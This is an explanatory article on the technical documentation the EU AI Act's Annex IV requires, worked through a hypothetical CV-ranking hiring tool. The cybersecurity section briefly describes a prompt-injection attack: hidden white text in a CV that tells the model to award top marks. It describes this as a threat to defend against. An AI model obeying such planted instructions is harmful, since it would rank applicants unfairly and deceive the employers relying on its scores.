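# Annex IV of the EU AI Act: what the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system must contain

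## What the technical documentation is for and who reads it

Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system must contain. A company must write this documentation before it sells the system or puts it into use. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as hiring or law enforcement, or because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. The Act follows an old method in European product law, in which a manufacturer keeps a file of evidence that its product meets the rules and hands it over when an inspector asks for it.

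The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to regulated products.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical firm of 40 people sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool compares CVs with the job advertisement and gives the recruiter a ranked list with a score for each applicant. The firm did not train the underlying model. It pays a larger company for access to a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies use to build their own systems. Under the Act, the firm is the provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

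The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as software that only puts CVs into a common format. The firm cannot use this exemption because it never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on how well they would do a job is profiling.

### What Article 11 requires

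Article 11(1), given as amended in the European Commission's *Article 11*, requires the provider to prepare the technical documentation before placing a high-risk system on the market or putting it into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must demonstrate that the system complies with the requirements in Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15), such as those on risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. It must also give national authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations designated to check systems) the information they need to assess compliance, "in a clear and comprehensive form".

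Everything in the file has to serve that purpose. Even a thousand pages of true statements about the ranking tool would fail if an inspector could not tell from them whether the tool is accurate enough. The purpose is the same for the simplified form for smaller companies, which the firm may use, and for the single file that makers of regulated products draw up to cover both the AI Act and product law.

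Annex IV then fixes the minimum contents. The Digital Omnibus left the list alone, so the nine points in the European Commission's *Annex IV* still hold:

| Point | What the file must contain |
|---|---|
| 1 | A general description: intended purpose (the use the provider specifies), version, hardware and software, user interface, instructions for use |
| 2 | A detailed description of the system's elements and development: design choices, architecture, data, oversight measures, testing, cybersecurity |
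| 3 | How the system functions and how people monitor and control it, with its limits, its accuracy for particular groups and its foreseeable risks |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit this system |
| 5 | The risk management system |
| 6 | Relevant changes the provider makes over the system's lifecycle |
| 7 | The harmonised standards applied or, where there are none, the solutions used instead |
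| 8 | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity |
| 9 | The arrangements for evaluating performance after sale, including the post-market monitoring plan |

The opening sentence of Annex IV requires the technical documentation to contain "at least" the information in the annex's nine points, so a provider can complete every point and still fall short. For example, none of the points covers the automatic logs that Article 12 requires, but the documentation must show compliance with all the Section 2 requirements, including Article 12.

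The other phrase, "as applicable", lets a provider leave out items about things its system doesn't have. The ranking tool is not a component of a physical product, for example, so the firm need not include photographs of a casing. The phrase is much less help to a provider that finds an item awkward or never collected the information.

### Systems already on the market

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on sale before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. According to the recitals, if at least one unit was lawfully sold before then, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays unchanged. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

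So the firm could sell its first licence in November 2027 and, with private employers as its only customers, never write the technical documentation. In practice, it could easily lose this exemption. Suppliers of general-purpose models replace them often, and it would be hard to argue that replacing the model that does the scoring leaves the design unchanged.

### Documents that resemble the file

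The employer receives the instructions for use required by Article 13, which explain what the tool is for, how accurate it is and how a recruiter should supervise it. Point 1 of Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include a copy of these instructions, but the Act gives the employer no right to the rest of the documentation.

The tool records logs automatically while it runs. The technical documentation should explain how the logging works, but the logs accumulate later, with each batch of applications.

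The quality management system under Article 17 consists of written policies and procedures for design, testing, data handling and staff responsibilities. A company can use one quality management system for everything it sells, but each high-risk AI system needs its own technical documentation.

The supplier of the general-purpose model also keeps technical documentation, but this is a different document despite the shared name, and it is governed by Annex XI. It describes the model, including its architecture and training, and the supplier provides it on request to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises such models) and to national authorities. The firm will not normally see it. The supplier must instead give the firm a separate, less detailed set of information intended for companies that build on the model. The amended Article 25(4) also requires the two companies to specify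 in a written agreement what further information, technical access and help the firm needs.

If a company decides that its system is not high-risk even though it is listed in Annex III, Article 6(4) requires the company to document that assessment before sale, and authorities may ask to see it. The maker of the CV-formatting software would write this assessment instead of an Annex IV file. The Digital Omnibus shortened the public registration entry for such systems but kept the requirement to document the assessment.

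### Who checks the file before sale

Before selling the tool, the firm must carry out its own conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Section 2 requirements. Under Annex VI, the firm verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the actual design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation.

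Among the uses listed in Annex III, notified bodies, which are outside assessors, currently have a role only for biometric systems such as remote face recognition, as the Act's recitals confirm. For regulated products, the law on that product determines whether a notified body must be involved. If so, its staff read the technical documentation before the system is released, and they can demand more evidence or further tests.

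For most systems in Annex III, the first outside reader is a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks systems already on sale, and it may never inspect the file. This is a weakness, since a provider assessing its own system has an incentive to be lenient. The file also has to be sufficient without explanation from its authors, because an inspector may open it six years later, when the engineers who tuned the scoring have left and the firm may have little other evidence to show.

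### Point 7 and the first harmonised standard

Point 7 concerns harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request to turn legal requirements into specifications. Once the Official Journal of the EU publishes a reference to such a standard, authorities must presume that a system following it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a page of questions and answers, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because authorities must disprove conformity. Under point 7, a provider lists the harmonised standards it applied. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the Section 2 requirements and list any other standards it used.

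So far there is one harmonised standard to list, EN 18286:2026, which sets out a quality management system for AI providers. It was written by CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that they adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, also dates the publication to October.

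On a literal reading, a firm that follows EN 18286 might not have to provide the detailed description, because point 7 calls for it only "where no such harmonised standards have been applied" and the firm has applied one.

That reading conflicts with what the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) ties it to Article 17, which is in Section 3 of the chapter rather than Section 2. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes a presumption of conformity that applies only to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that a given standard covers. Good testing procedures don't prove that the ranking tool treats older applicants accurately. Article 11 also requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance with Section 2, whatever the provider enters under point 7. The firm would be safest listing EN 18286 and also describing its solution for each Section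 2 requirement.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, would help even less. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. The firm can list ISO/IEC 42001 among its "other relevant standards", but this creates no presumption of conformity.

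The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: quality management, risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. European Parliament Research reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that every standard except EN 18286 was still under development in October 2026. If those standards are still unfinished in December 2027, providers will have to describe in detail, under point 7, how they met the requirements without them.

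Anyone who relies on these files is affected by how the standards are developed, because one line under point 7 may eventually replace many pages of description. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the organisation objected that CEN and CENELEC need not publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests.

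Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, noting that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies towards more open procedures, and published this request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

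### The apparent circle in point 8

Under point 8, the file must contain a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, the provider's signed statement under Article 47 that the system complies. But the declaration is based on the file, so each seems to require the other to exist first.

The firm writes the rest of the file, carries out the conformity assessment, signs the declaration, adds a copy to the file, and only then sells the tool. Article 11 sets the deadline for the file at the sale, so point 8, the copy of the declaration, can stay empty during the assessment. If a notified body has issued a certificate, the declaration must identify it, so the firm has to complete the declaration after the certificate is issued. The copy provides no evidence about the tool, but it shows an inspector who took legal responsibility for compliance.

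### Access, secrecy and fines

Market surveillance authorities have the widest access. The provider must give them the technical documentation on request, and Article 74 also gives them access to the training, validation and testing data. They can obtain the source code if they need it to assess conformity and the documents and tests have not been enough.

For the ranking tool, that authority is a national one. The amended Article 75 puts the AI Office in sole charge, with some exceptions, where the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. The firm buys its model from someone else, so the AI Office would take over only if the tool became part of such a platform, for example if a very large professional network built it into its site.

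Another company may also read the documentation. A reseller that substantially modifies the tool becomes its provider, and under the amended Article 25(2) the original firm must then supply documentation sufficient to assess compliance.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after placing the system on the market. It also requires member states to set rules for cases where the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then. Under Article 78, authorities and notified bodies must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it.

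Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body looking into age discrimination in hiring, also have access. The original Article 77 let them request documentation themselves, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority. Since the amendment, they must go through that authority and so depend on how quickly it acts. The authority has to grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer. However, the recitals state that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach a company directly, so how much the change limits them will vary by country.

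A provider that breaches its duties, including the duty to have proper technical documentation, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limits for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information are €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The European Union has now extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, which are companies just too large to count as SMEs. For a small firm with an annual turnover of €5 million, the maximum fines are therefore €150,000 and €50,000. The firm may worry more about losing its product, because an authority that finds no technical documentation can order the firm to provide it and can take the product off the market if the firm doesn't comply.

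### What the applicants can see

The people the tool ranks cannot read the technical documentation, and neither can journalists or researchers. A fair objection is that this excludes those with the most at stake.

The Act does require an employer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system on them. If the resulting decision significantly and adversely affects an applicant, Article 86 lets them demand that the employer explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can inspect the technical documentation. The firm must also register the tool in a public EU database, with its intended purpose, a short account of its inputs and logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use.

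The instructions must state the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A rejected 58-year-old applicant may therefore be able to look up how well the tool works for people her age. She cannot check the test reports and data behind that figure herself and has to rely on an authority to do so.

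## Describing the system, its design and its data

Point 1 and items (a) to (d) of point 2 in Annex IV cover what the system is, how the provider built it and what data went into it. The firm's engineers could probably write most of point 1 in a day or two. Point 2 will take much longer because it requires reasons as well as facts, and the supplier of the underlying model holds some of the facts.

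### Point 1: the general description

Point 1(a) starts with the intended purpose. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, divides this into the use, its context and its conditions. For a hiring tool, an adequate entry might state that it ranks applicants for office jobs in Germany and Austria, from CVs in German or English, for a trained recruiter who decides whom to invite to interview. An entry that said only "helps employers find the best people" would be useless to an inspector. If the firm leaves out the countries and languages, nobody can tell whether it tested the tool on the right people.

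The rest of point 1 is mostly a matter of fact:

| Item | An adequate entry for the ranking tool | What a poor entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) Version | Version 3.2, its date and its differences from 3.1 | Which version the rest of the file describes |
| 1(b) Connections | The employer's applicant database, and the video-interview software that receives the shortlist | That a second AI system acts on the ranking |
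| 1(c) Software versions | The model, the PDF reader and each software library, with update dates | The model, because the firm thinks of it as a service |
| 1(d) Forms of sale | A website for recruiters, and a programming interface (API) that job sites can build into their own pages | The API, whose users never see the firm's own screens and warnings |
| 1(e) Hardware | The servers, memory and network speed that the tool needs | What the tool needs when 5,000 people apply at once |
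| 1(g) and (h) Interface and instructions | A description of the screens and a copy of the instructions | That the screen hides applicants below a certain score |

Items (g) and (h) both require a basic description of the user interface, which looks like a drafting error. The firm can write one description and refer to it under both. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, offer guiding questions for providers of these recruitment tools. For the interface, they suggest screenshots and a description of whatever alerts the recruiter to information hidden by default, such as the rest of a shortened list.

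AESIA sometimes goes further than the law. For example, where Annex IV requires only "the name of the provider", AESIA also recommends describing the qualifications of the people who built the system.

### Points 2(a) and 2(b): development and design

Point 2(a) covers the methods and steps of development, including any ready-made models or tools from other companies. An adequate entry would follow the work in order: what recruiters wanted, which models the firm compared, how it wrote the prompts (the instructions it sends to the model) and what it changed after trials. AESIA also recommends listing the experiments and their effect on the choice of model. A poor entry would describe only the finished tool and omit the changes made during development.

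Point 2(b) covers the design, and the general logic is the easiest part to describe. The tool extracts skills and experience from each CV, compares them with the advertisement and scores the match from 0 to 100. The firm should also explain what a score of 70 means, and whether the recruiter ever sees an applicant who scores 20.

The firm must then give the reasons for its key design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about groups of people. Suppose its system scores applicants higher when their CVs resemble those of people the employer hired before. Writing that "the score reflects similarity to past hires" would only describe this choice. The firm would also have to explain why resemblance should predict good work, what evidence it has, and why it decided against scoring only the advertised skills.

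The documentation of a hiring system that compares applicants with past hires would also have to state the assumptions behind that method. One is that the employer chose well in the past, and another is that the applicants it rejected would have done worse, although nobody ever saw them do the job. A third is that someone who resembles no past hire, perhaps because of a foreign degree or a career break, is a weaker candidate, when she may only be an unusual one. This third assumption could decide the outcome for a 58-year-old applying to a company that has always hired people in their twenties. If the documentation states it, an inspector can ask for the evidence behind it.

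It is easy to state an assumption without justifying it. In one of AESIA's own examples, a staff-promotion tool looks for words such as "good" and "efficient" in written assessments and assigns them values. AESIA rightly presents this as an assumption that the provider should document, but the example includes no reason to think that praise measures merit, or that managers praise men and women in the same words.

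Point 2(b) also requires the provider to state what the system is designed to optimise for and how much the different parameters matter. If the firm adjusted its prompts until the rankings matched recruiters' old shortlists, it should say that the tool optimises for agreement with recruiters. "Candidate quality" would be a poor answer, because agreement with recruiters is different from performance in the job. Punzi and colleagues also ask about business targets such as time-to-hire. The firm should also explain what it left out of the score. AESIA gives the example of an insulin pump whose designers used blood sugar, pulse and blood pressure but rejected blood oxygen because it is hard to measure accurately.

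Finally, the provider must record any trade-offs it made in meeting the Section 2 requirements. In AESIA's example, the designers of a system for granting public aid accepted slightly more wrongful approvals to reduce the risk of wrongly refusing a family, and documented the reason and the consequences. The firm might similarly accept a less accurate ranking in exchange for scores that a recruiter can trace back to lines in the CV. To document this adequately, it would need to state how much accuracy it gave up, rather than claim that the tool is both as accurate and as transparent as possible, which is rarely true.

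### Point 2(c): architecture and computing resources

Point 2(c) requires the provider to explain how the software components feed into one another. Punzi and colleagues divide a typical recruitment tool into five stages: extracting information from CVs, encoding it in a form that a computer can compare, scoring, shortlisting, and the recruiter's final decision. An adequate entry would show these stages and name the company that runs each one. It would also mark which components use AI, as AESIA recommends.

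A diagram that shows CVs entering a box labelled "AI engine" and rankings coming out would be inadequate, because errors can start at any stage in between. If the software that reads CVs cannot handle a two-column layout, it may omit ten years of an applicant's experience. The scoring model will then give the applicant a low score even though it is working correctly.

Point 2(c) also covers the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system. The firm can list the servers it rented and its use of the supplier's model during development, but probably not the resources the supplier used for training. The description of computing resources may be the least useful item in point 2, although it would help an inspector who wanted to repeat the firm's tests.

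### Point 2(d): the data

Point 2(d) requires, "where relevant", datasheets that describe the training methods and training data. Datasheets come from earlier machine-learning practice. "Datasheets for Datasets" by Gebru and colleagues had set the de facto standard there, according to *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025).

If the firm had trained its own scoring model on 50,000 old job applications, it would name the employers, countries and years they came from and explain how it selected them from all those available. It would also explain who decided that an applicant counted as "suitable" and on what grounds, because a model trained on interview invitations learns to imitate recruiters. It would describe how it cleaned the data, because if it deleted every CV that its software could not read, it may have deleted most of the foreign applicants. AESIA recommends explaining why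 the provider removed unusual entries and keeping a sample of them.

Point 2(d) requires a description of the data. Under Article 10, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take into account the place and setting in which people will use the system. Article 10 requires the provider to examine the data for bias and look for gaps. Point 2(d) mentions neither task, but the provider must document both because the file must demonstrate compliance with all of Article 10.

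To check for bias, the firm may need sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity. In July 2026 the European Union moved the permission to use such data from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The firm may use them only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not earlier. The data may be gone by the time an inspector reads the file, so the firm should record its method and findings in the file.

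### When the provider did not train the model

The firm did no training itself and cannot see the supplier's training data. Under point 2(a), it can still name the model and version, explain why it chose them, and reproduce its prompts. It can also give settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, and explain how it detects changes the supplier makes to the model. AESIA would also like to know whether the supplier developed the model with high-risk uses in mind.

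But the firm cannot explain why the supplier designed the model as it did, because the supplier does not have to give its reasons to anyone but the authorities. Many suppliers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, whose transparency chapter is meant to give companies like the firm critical information while protecting confidentiality, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code leaves the main gaps open.

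They mark point 2(d) "not applicable" for a provider that does no training. Article 10(6) gives this reading some support, because it limits the data requirements to testing data when a system is developed without techniques that involve training. But a trained model still scores the applicants, and its training data affect them no matter who collected the data. Article 10(6) does not make clear whether it covers such a provider.

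The firm would be safer writing a short entry than "not applicable". It could state who trained the model, attach the public summary that the supplier must publish, and list what it asked for and did not get. It could also refer to its own tests, such as how the score changes when the firm removes one detail from a CV. These tests are only a partial substitute, because a model that saw a public test dataset during training will do misleadingly well on it, and the firm cannot check whether this happened.

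### What the supplier must provide

The written agreement under Article 25(4) is supposed to fill such gaps, and the amended text names AI models among the things the agreement covers. But the Act does not list what a supplier must hand over.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sees some merit in this flexibility but also warns that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may refuse to supply high-risk systems at all. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, had support or input for the series from members including Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in the question. The warning is still plausible, and a firm of 40 people cannot dictate terms to a large AI company. Under *Recital 90*, the European Commission could recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that none have appeared.

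It may not be clear who should sign. Schnurr points out that a company buying access through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's developer. If the ranking tool looks up an unfamiliar foreign degree through a web search, the search company may not know that it is contributing to a high-risk system. Schnurr leaves open whether such services are exempt.

The Act exempts third parties from the written agreement if they offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. The firm can therefore use an open-source PDF reader without an agreement, though it must still describe the reader in its file. Article 25(4) expressly excludes general-purpose AI models from this exemption, even open-source ones, without stating a reason. A likely reason is that the model does the work that most needs explaining, and an open licence may reveal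 little about how its developer trained it. But a small firm that downloads a free model would probably struggle to get the developer to sign an agreement.

Article 25(2) covers the case where someone turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one. It would not help the firm, which buys a model rather than a system, but it could help an employer that ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot instead of the ranking tool. Schnurr thinks using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would probably change its intended purpose and make the user its provider. The employer would then need its own Annex IV file for the authorities.

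The chatbot's maker, as the initial provider, would have to cooperate closely with the employer. It would have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give targeted access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the maker has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer to write the technical documentation without a right to the maker's help under Article 25(2).

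### When there is no training data at all

A rival's tool contains no trained model. Its developers interviewed recruiters and wrote several hundred rules, from which the program infers skills that a CV does not mention: anyone who has run a payroll, for instance, can use a spreadsheet. (A simple points table would probably need no file, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people.)

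Under Article 10(6), the data requirements apply only to the rival's testing data, and most of point 2(d) does not apply. Point 2(b) becomes more demanding, because every rule is a design choice. A rule that deducts points for a year out of work is based on the assumption that the gap makes someone a worse employee, and it will mostly penalise parents, carers and people who have been ill. Because the developers wrote the rule themselves, they cannot claim not to know the reason for it.

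In that respect Annex IV suits this tool better than the firm's. But it leaves a different gap, because no item requires a datasheet about the recruiters, whose opinions play much the same role as training data. If all the recruiters came from one bank, the rules will reflect that bank's habits. The developers should explain under point 2(a) whom they interviewed and how they settled disagreements.

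### Turning the list into templates

AESIA's guide quotes Annex IV item by item, with a checklist under each. The guide grew out of Spain's pilot sandbox, a scheme in which companies and authorities try out the Act's rules together. Its two running examples, on staff promotions and public aid, are illustrations, and AESIA does not report how any real file was assessed. The guide is therefore good evidence of what one national agency would like to see, but not of what is enough to comply. The December 2025 revision also predates the Digital Omnibus.

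TechOps, published in August 2025, has separate templates for data, models and applications. The people responsible for each part fill in their own template and refer to the others instead of copying them. This works well inside a large company. But a firm that gets its model from a supplier would need the supplier to fill in the model template, and the Act doesn't oblige the supplier to use it.

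Lucaj and colleagues revised the templates after interviews with 15 people, most of them technical staff in industry. Many did not know what the Act requires them to document, and some developers saw no reason to record hyperparameters, the settings that control training. The team then tried the templates on a dataset of skin tones, a model that outlines people's bodies in photos, and a safety system for construction sites. The resulting documentation shows that most people in the dataset have light skin and that the model works slightly less well for some body shapes.

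These trials show that the templates can bring out facts a later developer needs. They are weaker evidence that the templates provide enough documentation to certify compliance, because Lucaj and colleagues report no conformity assessment. One of the authors had also led the research behind the skin-tone dataset, and that familiarity makes data much easier to document than if it had been bought.

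The guiding questions by Punzi and colleagues come closest to the firm's situation because the researchers assumed a recruitment tool that uses another company's model without further training. They developed the questions with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The 488 questions, grouped under 94 checklist items, cover Articles 9 to 15 as well as Annex IV. The question about sensitive data cites Article 10(5), which the Digital Omnibus deleted.

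So far the researchers have demonstrated the questions only on a simplified example, with one question for each article and a list of evidence that might answer it. The example shows that the questions lead to specific evidence, such as saved prompts and tests of individual CV details. The researchers have yet to run user studies. Unlike a bank, which has a compliance department, the firm may have only one engineer with an afternoon to spend on the 488 questions.

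## Documenting tests, risks, human oversight and later changes

Most of the remaining items in Annex IV require evidence of how the tool behaves. The firm must report its tests, explain what could go wrong and what it has done about it, and plan for the product to keep changing after the sale.

### One test result, three points

Suppose the firm tests its tool on 2,000 past applicants whom two experienced recruiters have already judged suitable or unsuitable from their CVs. The tool is correct when it scores a suitable applicant above 50, or an unsuitable one at 50 or below. The figures here are invented.

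| Applicants | Tested | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 50 or younger | 1,800 | 1,650 | about 92% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |

The problem is hard to see in the overall figure because older applicants make up only a tenth of the test. If the tool were right for only 100 of the 200 older applicants, no better than a coin toss, its overall accuracy would still be 87.5%.

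Point 2(g) covers the test itself. The firm would state where the 2,000 CVs came from, who judged them, what happened when the two recruiters disagreed, and which version of the tool and the model it tested. It would give the results by group, because the point includes metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts". It must also attach the test logs and, in the European Commission's text of the annex, "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". "All" means that if the tool scored 68% for older applicants in March and 75% in June, after the firm reworked its prompts, both reports belong in the file.

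Point 3 covers what the result shows about the tool's capabilities and limits. The firm must state the 75% as well as the 90%, because Point 3 requires accuracy for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Point 3 doesn't specify which groups. The firm can test for age and sex fairly easily, but ethnicity and disability are sensitive data, which it may use only under the conditions of Article 4a. It should name the groups it did not test, or a reader may assume it found no problem with accuracy for them.

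It should also give the number of people behind each percentage. With 200 older applicants, the margin of error on the 75% is about 6 points either way. With only 20, it would be about 19 points, and an inspector could learn very little from the figure.

Point 4 requires the firm to explain why its metrics suit this system. If the firm reports that the tool is 90% accurate, it must also explain why the share of correct classifications shows whether the tool does its job, which is difficult for a ranking tool.

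### Why accuracy may be the wrong measure for a ranking

Accuracy measures whether the tool scores each applicant on the correct side of a threshold, but a recruiter reads CVs in ranked order. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are suitable, and the recruiter reads only the first ten CVs. If the tool ranks the 20 suitable applicants first and scores only them above the threshold of 50, its accuracy is 100%. But if the older suitable applicants are all ranked 11th to 20th, the recruiter reads none of their CVs.

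Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. Suppose half the people in each age group of the test were suitable, and in 45 of its 50 mistakes about older applicants, the tool scored a suitable person too low. It then missed 45 of the 100 suitable older applicants. If it missed 75 of the 900 suitable younger ones, suitable older applicants were more than five times as likely to be missed. The accuracy rates of 75% for older applicants and 92% for younger ones do not show this difference.

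When few applicants are suitable, a tool can score high on accuracy by rejecting people. If only ten in 100 are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is 90% accurate.

For this tool, a better measure might be the share of suitable applicants who reach the first ten places, calculated separately for each group. Another is how often the tool ranks the more suitable of two applicants first. The firm can still report accuracy, which is easy to understand and check, as long as it explains what accuracy doesn't measure. Every metric here depends on two recruiters' judgement of who is suitable.

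### Who decides whether 75% is good enough

Annex IV does not set a minimum level of accuracy. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but it gives no number either. Documentation that truthfully reports 75% accuracy meets the accuracy-reporting requirement in point 3 of Annex IV, but may also show that the system breaches Article 15.

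Article 9 requires providers to define their own metrics and thresholds, suited to the intended purpose, before they test against them. If the firm decided in January that accuracy should be at least 85% for every group, the June result is a failure. If it chose 70% after seeing the result, the dates on the reports should show that.

The firm might argue that recruiters working without the tool do even worse with older applicants. That could be fair, but the firm would need to have tested the recruiters too. It would also have to explain why matching a biased process is appropriate when the tool could apply the same bias at hundreds of employers.

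### Point 5: the risk management system

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to repeat these steps throughout the system's life. Point 5 of Annex IV requires a detailed description of this process, and point 3 requires information on the foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk.

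One risk of the ranking tool is that suitable people over 50 miss interviews because of their age. The firm uses the test to estimate how often this happens. The firm must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer setting the tool to reject everyone who scores below 50 points without anyone reading their CVs.

Article 9 puts design changes ahead of warnings. The firm might remove graduation dates from CVs before scoring, then repeat the test, since other details, such as a reference to old software, could still indicate an applicant's age. If accuracy for older applicants rises to 86%, the firm must decide whether it can accept the remaining gap and record who decided and why. A poor entry would list "bias" as a medium risk, "regular testing" as the remedy and "low" as the resulting risk, without explaining how the three are connected.

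### Human oversight, twice

Points 2(e) and 3 both cover human oversight. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the measures needed under Article 14, including what recruiters need in order to interpret a score. Point 3 covers those measures again, but includes the technical measures "put in place" to help with interpretation. The overlap lets an inspector compare the measures the provider judged necessary with those it implemented. If the assessment concludes that recruiters must see why someone scored 20, but the tool shows only the number, the documentation will show that a necessary measure is missing.

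Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it. It is therefore not enough for the documentation to say "The recruiter makes the final decision", because a recruiter with an hour to review 300 applications will not get far down the ranked list. An adequate assessment would start from those working conditions and might conclude that the tool should mix a few low-ranked CVs into the first page.

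The firm could also test this by planting 20 wrongly ranked CVs in a trial and counting how many the recruiters notice. If they notice only four, their power to override the tool protects few applicants.

### Cybersecurity

Point 2(h) reads only "cybersecurity measures put in place", so the firm has to look to Article 15 for the detail. Article 15 names attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or feeding a model inputs designed to make it fail. An applicant could attempt the second kind by adding white text on a white background that tells the model to give the CV top marks. An adequate entry would explain how the tool removes hidden text and report how many doctored CVs still got through. An entry about encrypted storage would not address this attack.

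Under a rule that the 2026 amendment added in Article 42(3), authorities must treat a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, and meets that law's conditions. According to the recitals, the rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act. The amendment does not delete point 2(h), so the provider still has to describe its cybersecurity measures.

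### What an inspector can test

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, broke the Act's requirements into smaller parts and matched each with ways of checking it. They call a check a "test" if it measures how the system behaves, and a "control" if it looks at processes, records or safeguards. The balance varies a great deal:

| Requirement | Tests | Controls |
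|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 5 | 2 |
| Fairness | 2 | 3 |
| Technical documentation | 1 | 4 |
| Risk management | 1 | 8 |
| Human oversight | 0 | 7 |

An inspector can test only the entries on performance and validation. With the firm's test data, the inspector could rerun the 2,000 CVs to see whether the 75% in points 2(g) and 3 is right, or submit doctored CVs to check point 2(h). These tests cannot establish whether the firm's reasons under point 4 are good, whether it followed the risk process in point 5, or whether its history of changes under point 6 is complete. For those entries, the inspector depends on documents and on questioning the people who wrote them.

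The line is less strict than the table suggests. One of the controls is confirming that a person can take over from the system, which an inspector can do by trying it. The trial with planted CVs would also measure oversight directly. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their mapping as exhaustive. They illustrate it with a system at the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on vehicles, so it is unclear how well the mapping would work for hiring.

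### Changes after the sale

Rerunning a test also requires the version that the firm originally tested, and software rarely stays the same for long. Annex IV deals with change in two places, and the Act adds a category with much heavier consequences:

| Kind of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-determined change, point 2(f) | A planned monthly update to the list of recognised job titles | Describe the change, its effect on performance and the safeguards in advance |
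| Relevant change during the lifecycle, point 6 | A faster PDF reader that extracts the same text | Record the change and update the file |
| Substantial modification, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | Using the tool to choose staff for dismissal | Carry out a new conformity assessment |

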